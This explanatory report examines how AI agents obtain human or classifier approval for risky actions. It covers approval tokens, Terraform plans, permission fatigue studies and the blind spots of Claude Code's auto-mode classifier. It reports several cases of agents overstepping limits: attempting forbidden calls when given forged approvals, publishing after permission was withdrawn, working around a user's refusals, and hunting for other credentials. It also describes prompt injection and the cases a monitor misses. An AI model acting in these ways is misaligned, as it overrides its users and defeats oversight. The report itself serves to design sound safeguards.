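The agent should not be able to issue tokens, but seeing one does little harm, because a copied token permits only the deletion that the manager has already approved, and only once. Software outside the model must check the token. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that told models in their prompts that risky calls needed a signed token. With a forged record in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 did so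 every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. These are older models, but the external check rejected every call without a valid token, whichever model made it. A later version with single-use tokens refused all 452 attempts to reuse one. That test ran in a single process, so it doesn't show what would happen if two servers received the same token at once.

If a deletion fails halfway, the database undoes the whole transaction, including the mark that the token was used, so the harness can safely try again. An email server does not guarantee this kind of rollback. *Agenra* (2026), a language for defining what agents may do, uses one-time permits tied to an exact operation and its arguments. It consumes the permit before the tool runs and does not return it if the tool fails. This is the safer rule for anything outside the database, because a call may send the email before it fails.

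### Checking the approval again at execution

Santos-Grueiro's own system, CommitGate, applies the same idea to services with different owners. One service may record approvals while another stores the data, so they can't share a transaction. The approval service issues a short-lived reservation for the exact change, and the data service uses up that reservation as it makes the change.

A service must check every condition against the same approval. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket is then updated to version 8, and someone approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval names the current version, both checks will pass, although nobody now agrees to change version 8. The account token avoids this by keeping the approver, the expiry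 time and the digest in one record.

Agents can't be relied on to notice that an approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which the prompt stated an authorization rule and then something the rule depended on changed. Without a notice, all five went ahead in most cases, even when they could have found the change by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In separate coding tasks, these GPT and Claude models tried to publish to production after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether its own data had changed accepted all 12 attempts, while one that rechecked the approval accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a test environment, the alternative given in its instructions.

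Some toolkits give the model no chance to detect changes after approval. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, runs an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside world. In tests with LangChain, CommitGate blocked 28 unauthorized writes that the toolkit would have carried out. Santos-Grueiro was testing his own system, and its guarantee holds only if approval records are accurate and every change passes through the check. The check took less than a millisecond on average, in an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

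### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, HashiCorp's program for creating and changing cloud infrastructure, has long offered something close to consent tied to one action. An engineer describes the servers and databases they want in a configuration file. `terraform plan` then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, and the option `-out` saves this plan to a file. The engineer can read the saved plan with `terraform show` and carry it out with `terraform apply`.

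According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform then performs the operations in the saved plan and accepts no further planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions. Nobody can approve a plan for the test environment and redirect it to production with an extra setting. If the engineer runs `terraform apply` without a file, Terraform makes a new plan and prompts for approval. When prompts are turned off, it treats the answer as no and the operation fails, unless the user has also chosen automatic approval.

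Terraform detects stale plans by comparing versions of its state, the record it keeps of the infrastructure it manages. A reply in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that each saved version of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial number that rises with each new version. The plan file contains both values, and they must match those of the latest state when someone applies the plan. Kansberry reported getting the error when neither value had changed, and the thread doesn't resolve why.

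This check also makes a plan usable only once, since applying it changes the state. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user finds that a plan is stale even after a run that failed partway, which makes sense because the partial run has already changed things. Terraform also rejects a plan if the configuration now uses different external components, as Satish B (2026) found in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions*.

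Two gaps need to be filled before agents use saved plans. The serial number describes Terraform's record, not the cloud itself, so the staleness check still passes if an engineer resizes a server by hand. Terraform also treats passing the plan file as approval and applies the plan without prompting, even if it deletes resources. That works when the person who runs the command has read the plan. As with account deletion, the harness should let an agent create plans but withhold the credentials for applying them.

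### Pausing a run until someone answers

A manager may take days to answer, and the agent's program may restart in the meantime. Several frameworks therefore save the run, stop it, and resume it when the answer arrives.

| Framework | How a developer requests approval | What happens on resumption |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Calls `interrupt()` within a step | The step restarts from its first line |
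| OpenAI Agents SDK | Sets `needsApproval` on a tool | The run continues from the interrupted point |
| Agno | Sets `requires_confirmation` on a tool | The run continues with the call confirmed or rejected |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | Sets `requiresApproval` on a tool | The agent's code restarts, but finished calls return their logged results |

LangGraph is LangChain's framework for building agents as a graph of steps, called nodes. Its `interrupt()` function saves the graph's state and shows the approver whatever the developer passes to it, such as the list of accounts. The program can wait indefinitely for an answer. To continue, it supplies the same thread ID and the answer, which becomes the return value of `interrupt()`.

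OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a toolkit that stops a run before making any call that needs approval. The run returns a list of pending calls, which the application approves or rejects one by one. The application can store the whole run as text in a database and reload it later. OpenAI warns against leaving secrets in the stored run, and recommends recording the version of the agent's code, since a developer may have changed the code by the time someone answers.

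Agno, another framework, publishes a small test that developers could copy for any of these systems. A scripted stand-in for the model sends a request to publish a report. The test rejects the request and checks that nothing was published, then approves a second request and checks that the report was published exactly once.

An answer that resumes a run is not always good evidence of consent. LangChain recommends that when an outside system handles approvals, the program should treat the answer only as a sign that someone has returned, and look up the decision in that system. It also advises rechecking prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. In the sample interface in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the approve button sends the fixed name "admin" as the approver. A real application would have to take the approver's name from their login and check their authority,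 or its audit log could not show that an authorized person approved the action.

### Repeated side effects and idempotency keys

LangGraph's restart can repeat actions that have already run. Suppose one step emails 212 customers that their accounts are about to close, then calls `interrupt()` to ask the manager a question. When the manager answers, the step starts again from the first line and emails all 212 customers a second time. If the step also keeps asking until it gets a clear answer, each new answer makes it run the earlier rounds again.

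LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate step, but it still surprises people. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that splitting steps in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer found an internal flag that shows whether a step is resuming, but it can't be used to detect a resume because it also turns on when LangGraph retries a step for other reasons.

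Splitting the step keeps a pause from causing repeated actions, but a crash can still cause them. If the program sends the emails and then fails before recording that the step is complete, a retry sends them again. Cloudflare's log of finished calls helps with pauses, but it can't include a call whose result never arrived.

An idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action, prevents these repeats. The program sends the key with the request, and the receiving service stores it with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without performing the action again.

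```python
def send_closing_notice(run_id, account):
    email_service.send(
        to=account.email,
        template="account-closing",
        idempotency_key=f"{run_id}:closing-notice:{account.id}",
    )
```

The key must be the same on every attempt, so it can be built from the run and the account. A random key generated inside the step would change after each restart and wouldn't prevent duplicate emails. The service also has to support keys. If it doesn't, the program can keep its own list of sent emails, but if it crashes between sending an email and recording it, the list won't show whether that email was sent. The program should then check with the service or ask a person.

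A payment needs both an idempotency key and a single-use approval token. If the confirmation of an invoice payment is lost, the used token stops a second attempt from paying, but the harness has no record of whether the first attempt went through. The idempotency key lets it resend the same request under the same approval and get the result.

### One action, a plan or a class of actions

Approving each action separately is precise but tiring. An approver can also accept a whole plan or give standing permission for a class of actions.

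| Consent to | Example | When it fits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Delete these 212 accounts | The action is rare or hard to undo | Prompts pile up |
| A plan | Make these 14 changes to the servers | The steps are known beforehand | A later step depends on an earlier result |
| A class | Delete accounts created by automated tests, up to 50 a day, until 31 December | The work is routine and mistakes are cheap | The class includes a case nobody imagined |

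A saved Terraform plan is a good basis for consent because it lists each change. A prose plan, such as "tidy the test data, then redeploy", leaves the agent to choose the targets, just as "clean up old branches" did. When a step depends on an earlier result, the plan can at least limit what the step may do, for example to moving invoices into the account created by the previous step. If the agent departs from the plan, the harness has to ask for consent again.

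Standing permission is often much broader than it looks. In OpenAI's toolkit, an ordinary approval covers only one call. OpenAI's *human in the loop*, the guide for the Python version, says that `always_approve=True` extends the approval to every later call of the same tool in that run. If the tool cancels orders, someone who chooses this option while looking at one order has also agreed to cancelling any other order later in that run.

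These permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval during a run. They found that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. Anthropic's Claude Code does narrow permissions when a user switches it to auto mode. It drops standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, but keeps narrow ones.

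### ConLeash offers narrower permissions

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system designed to narrow standing permission. It sits between an application and its MCP tools and describes each call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. When it asks for approval, it lets the user choose how far the permission extends. For example, a user whose agent wants to search for a price list can allow searches in the current file or in the whole sales folder. Later searches within the chosen boundary run without a prompt, but a search of the user's home directory triggers a new one. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would have allowed that search too.

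The team tested ConLeash on 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents every day. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow, and the team balanced the order of the two interfaces.

With ConLeash, 46.3% of decisions were standing permissions, compared with 13.3% in the usual interface. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of tool calls, so these needed no prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. People seem willing to give standing permission when they can limit it. But the 46.3% doesn't measure whether the limits they chose were sensible, and 16 volunteers are a small sample for a team testing its own design.

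Participants also wrote 48 absolute rules, such as never sending a tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. The other three were too vague, for example "don't touch my photos".

The team also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, while an ordinary "always allow" flagged none. The comparison favours ConLeash because its own definition of a boundary determined which calls counted, and many of those calls may have been harmless. A language model must first interpret each call, which takes 4.69 seconds without caching. The 8.2 milliseconds that the paper emphasises covers only the rule check that follows. ConLeash also doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today", so permissions can still accumulate.

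### When people write the rules in advance

Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a different kind of standing permission on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

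One group of participants approved or denied every action. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless. The third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

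| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules were the worst protected. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people asked to approve every action, but the estimate of time saved was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

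Most of the rules left the decision for later, as participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. All the assistant's attempts to access private information were excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked only excessive actions there. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and only ten of the 35 chose "never".

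It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more when asked. They accepted 66.8% of the excessive actions put to them, against 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection may explain part of this gap, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But it doesn't explain why the rule-writing group was less protected overall, because that figure also counts automatic blocks. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, but the study can't test this. It also used a simulation with nothing at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

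Participants in the ConLeash study were much more willing to decide future cases than Yan's participants, who wrote rules in advance. The ConLeash participants had more experience with agents, but they were also asked different questions. ConLeash showed them a real call, with a folder or a recipient, and asked how far to extend the permission. Yan's participants had to decide about "spending money" in general. That favours asking for standing permission when a concrete call comes up, and offering a narrow scope based on that call. Yan similarly suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient only. Neither study directly compared asking when a call comes up with asking in advance.

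### Consent when an agent delegates

Agents often hand part of a task to another agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to help tidy the customer database, and the agent tells a second agent to delete all inactive accounts. To the second agent, this looks like a clear order from its user, although no person gave it. Anthropic noticed this problem in Claude Code and checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, while the check can still show that the agent chose the deletion itself. Before the second agent's results go back, another check reviews what it did. If that check finds something wrong, it only adds a warning, so it can't replace consent before a deletion.

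OpenAI's toolkit sends approval requests from nested agents up to the original run, where the application can show them to the person who started it. A developer can also require approval for the delegation itself, but a user who agrees to let a second agent work on the database has not yet agreed to any deletion. The second agent's approval request should therefore include the user's original words along with its preview, so that the user can see how the task has expanded.

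A token for one exact action can pass safely from one agent to another, because it permits the same action whoever presents it. Standing permission should be narrowed before it is passed on. If the first agent may delete any test account, and the second only has to remove those from last week's tests, the harness should give the second agent permission to delete only those accounts. The user may also cancel a branch of the work while the second agent still has an approved request waiting. Santos-Grueiro's check at execution refuses requests from a cancelled branch, even if the approval is still valid.

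## How well people review what they are asked to approve

An approval token can ensure that the live run deletes exactly the 212 accounts on the list, but not that the manager read it. If the list includes customers who log in through a partner's website and the manager approves it out of habit, the harness will delete their accounts. The protection that consent adds therefore depends on how often people notice a harmful request.

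### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

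Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that allows or blocks each call in place of the user. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
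| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check alongside the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, which could explain part of the drop.

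Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that it was making auto mode the default on most plans. The article doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Those who approved a deletion in an artificial project may have been careless, or may have decided that nothing there mattered. People would probably check a command more carefully if it threatened their own database, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Owners might reject well over 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at four times that rate they would still approve almost half.

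Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

Anthropic's data from real sessions is consistent with the experiment's result. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users had real projects at stake,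 but they also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees a rate this high as a sign that many users click by reflex, but attentive users could also approve this often, because most requests are harmless.

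If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves 99.0%. A reviewer who catches harmful requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did approves about 99.9%, and one who never looks approves 100%. These reviewers let through zero, about nine and ten harmful requests respectively, but their approval rates differ by at most one percentage point. Distinguishing them requires requests already known to be harmful, which is why the experiment is more informative than the usage data.

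Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently engage more with plans than with single commands, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how much harm they catch. A plan offers more to disagree with, such as its method or scope, and a user may reject one simply to get a different design.

The settings people choose show more clearly how much they dislike prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have broad rules for interpreters such as Python, although it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. The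 two kinds of rule differ little in practice, since a Python script can delete files too. These users may read every prompt that still appears, but they are never asked to review the commands their rules cover.

Some people seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns. Watching for trouble can work when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not with a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

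### Habituation or earned trust

People could also approve more over time because they have learned that the agent is reliable. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this earned trust from habituation, in which people stop looking closely because earlier requests were fine. They studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. Their sample covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

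Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. These rates are far below 97%, partly because a reviewer can also leave comments without approving or requesting changes.

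The researchers checked several explanations for the rise:

- Reviewers might have become more lenient towards everyone. But approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose.
- Later pull requests might have been easier to review. Their median size stayed about the same, although size is only a rough guide to difficulty.
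- Agents might have improved over the period. In a statistical model that included both the date and each person's experience, experience predicted approval and the date contributed little.
- Reviewers might have been inspecting the code less closely. They wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because reviewers left fewer comments. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. This isn't convincing. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults to write about. It is also reasonable to spend less time checking a source that has proved reliable.

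The other checks are also inconclusive. The contrast with human-written code rules out general leniency, but improving agents would produce the same contrast. The analysis of dates is only weak evidence against improvement in the agents, because a person who reviews steadily gains experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes any time the request spent in a queue.

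Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that if the agents improved, the reviewers were right to approve more. Their study shows that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that they miss more faults. Anthropic's experiment measured missed harm but didn't follow the same people over time. To tell habituation from earned trust, researchers would need to plant known faults in each reviewer's queue, both early and late.

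### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

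The interviews suggest several reasons for the decline. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but `make clean` and `python3 setup.py` look routine whatever they do. Someone who reads selectively is therefore likely to skip the requests whose effects are hidden.

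These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Yan compared what participants said with what they did when supervising a simulated assistant. Before the simulation, participants gave their views on example actions. Those who then wrote rules later received 56 prompts in total about excessive actions of a kind they had personally said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Participants also reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, including the one that protected them least.

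Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. A system can use these approvals to suggest a rule, but it should ask the user before adopting it.

One person they interviewed refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. The person couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An agent that is refused access to a password file may reasonably look for a solution that doesn't need the password, but it should not look for the password somewhere else. A prompt could let the user choose between refusing one step and refusing any step with the same purpose, and the harness would have to enforce that choice.

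### Four ways of showing the same request

Wang and colleagues reviewed agent products and found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Products tend to reserve more informative displays for other decisions, showing changed lines for file edits and an outline for plans.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they see more information. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note from a supplier makes the agent put the detailed rows of each invoice in `report.csv` instead, and the agent asks permission to send the auditor that file. The user has already approved the recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

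The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. For the invoices, it showed just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It also highlighted the log entries that supported this. It didn't indicate whether the action broke the instructions.

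Each person judged 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, which made 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Missed harm | False blocks | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

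Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which reduced missed harm from 55.0% to 32.5%. The fourth interface, which rearranged the information in the third, had 7.9 percentage points less missed harm after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, so rearranging may not have helped. People did decide about five seconds faster with the fourth interface. Both of the fuller interfaces took at least twice as long as the short description, and participants rated them considerably more demanding.

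Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved seven out of 30 with each of the fuller interfaces. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that people may need to see each file the data passed through. This comparison is very rough, with only 30 decisions per interface.

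Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept participants alert. Those who saw only a short description caught 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers, who met a single dangerous command in a session of routine ones, caught 13.6%. The people and tasks were different, so the rarity of dangerous commands may explain only part of the gap. But the error rates in the table would probably be higher in ordinary work, where someone may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one appears.

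Participants also never saw an incorrect consequence statement. In a separate test, the program that detects these consequences flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. People may stop checking the details once they trust the summary, and the researchers haven't tested whether people would notice a wrong one. Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to worry. People looked for mistakes in records of agents' work, and a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

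### Fewer requests, with more in each

Informative previews are practical only if there are few of them. At the median times in the experiment, reviewing 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes, and reviewing 100 prompts arranged by consequence would take about 55. People who already turn off prompts to save time are unlikely to accept that. The harness should first remove the prompts that don't need a person by staging changes to local files and letting harmless dry runs proceed. It can then use narrow standing permissions, like those in ConLeash, for routine calls.

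It is less clear that showing people fewer prompts makes them review the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's study, people who saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed some harmless actions, blocked no more of the excessive actions than people who saw all 18. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more. Together, the studies give some support for cutting hundreds of prompts to a few, but little reason to expect a benefit from cutting 18 to ten.

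Fewer prompts would still save time. Another way to reduce harm is to keep bad requests from reaching people. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The choice of oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

When a prompt is necessary, it should show the action's effects alongside the user's original instructions. Describing the effects alone may not be enough. Yan's prompts already named the data, recipient or amount involved, but people who reviewed every action still let many excessive ones through. Approval ranged from 20.6% for a public post saying that the user was travelling to 88.2% for an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People can understand what a phone call does and still overlook that nobody asked for it. Hossain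 and colleagues' third interface added the user's instructions and the log at the same time, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped more.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend stating whether an action can be undone and how. Practitioners say they consider this when deciding, so it seems worth including, but the study didn't test whether it improves their decisions.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans. None of these studies measures whether people catch more harm by reviewing whole plans. A harmful detail may also appear only after approval. Leaving all review until the end can let an early mistake spoil everything built on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

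For the account clean-up, this suggests asking the manager for approval twice. The agent would first show its plan, including how it will identify inactive customers, so the manager can point out that some log in through a partner's website. It would then show the accounts selected for deletion, next to the manager's original instructions and a warning that the deletion is permanent.

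## Letting a program give or refuse approval

A manager can reasonably answer two requests about an account clean-up. Nobody can give the same attention to the hundreds of shell commands a coding agent may run in a day, and most people don't seem to try. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let a second model approve or refuse their coding agents' requests. This model can answer every request, but it has to infer from the conversation what the user would have agreed to, and many of its mistakes are errors in that inference.

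### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic explained how auto mode works in Claude Code. Each tool call takes one of three routes:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control.
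3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this version, works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt, and most calls pass at this point. Only a block verdict triggers the slower second stage, in which the model rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

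The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services without good reason, and skipping review on shared systems. In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the PocketOS deletion, an agent gets a login error and searches the machine for other tokens. The rules also require the classifier to judge a command by its effects, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script contains.

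After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### What the classifier can't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results that tools return.

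Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Removing the tool results protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Those instructions may take over the agent, but they can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

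Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, when it was also given explanations and results. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier has little information about the objects an action affects. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. The same restriction applies to dry runs, because a preview is a tool result. When the account-deletion tool lists 212 accounts, the classifier doesn't receive the list and has to evaluate the live run from the arguments and the user's request.

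Anthropic has since filled some of this gap. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and shows the classifier whether there is any. Developers can also use a field called `classifierContext` to attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. A company could use this field to pass on the number of accounts in a preview.

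### Seventeen catches and forty false blocks

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of calls. One set contained harmless calls from its own employees' work. Another contained overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | False blocks among 10,000 real calls | Missed harm among 52 real overeager actions | Missed harm among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
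|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 20 of an agent's next 10,000 calls are harmful, the full classifier would catch about 17 at these rates and miss about three. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless calls, so only about three blocks in ten would be correct. The first stage alone would catch about two more harmful calls but block almost 850 harmless ones.

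A person who had to handle every block might start ignoring them, with 40 false alarms for 17 real ones. In auto mode, the agent usually responds to a block by trying something else, so a false block causes fairly little disruption. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to make about 5,000 harmless calls to reach the limit of twenty blocks through false blocks alone. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because a classifier that lacks information about a company's servers may keep blocking the same kind of harmless call.

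The limit on consecutive blocks matters because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss a harmful action. If an agent tried three harmful routes to the same result, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 43% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a classifier that recognises one will often recognise a similar one. Still, the added risk is a good reason to call in a person after three blocks instead of letting the agent keep trying.

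The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the classifier should see, so the result may overstate how well the final design works. The set also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

### When the user's words don't cover the action

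In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (a git command that overwrites the history on a server), but allowed it because something in the conversation looked like permission. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

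By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a strict test for clearing a block. The user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block because it doesn't name the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it should continue to apply. These requirements come close to explicit consent, but a model still has to apply them to ordinary conversation, and the documentation gives no miss rate for them.

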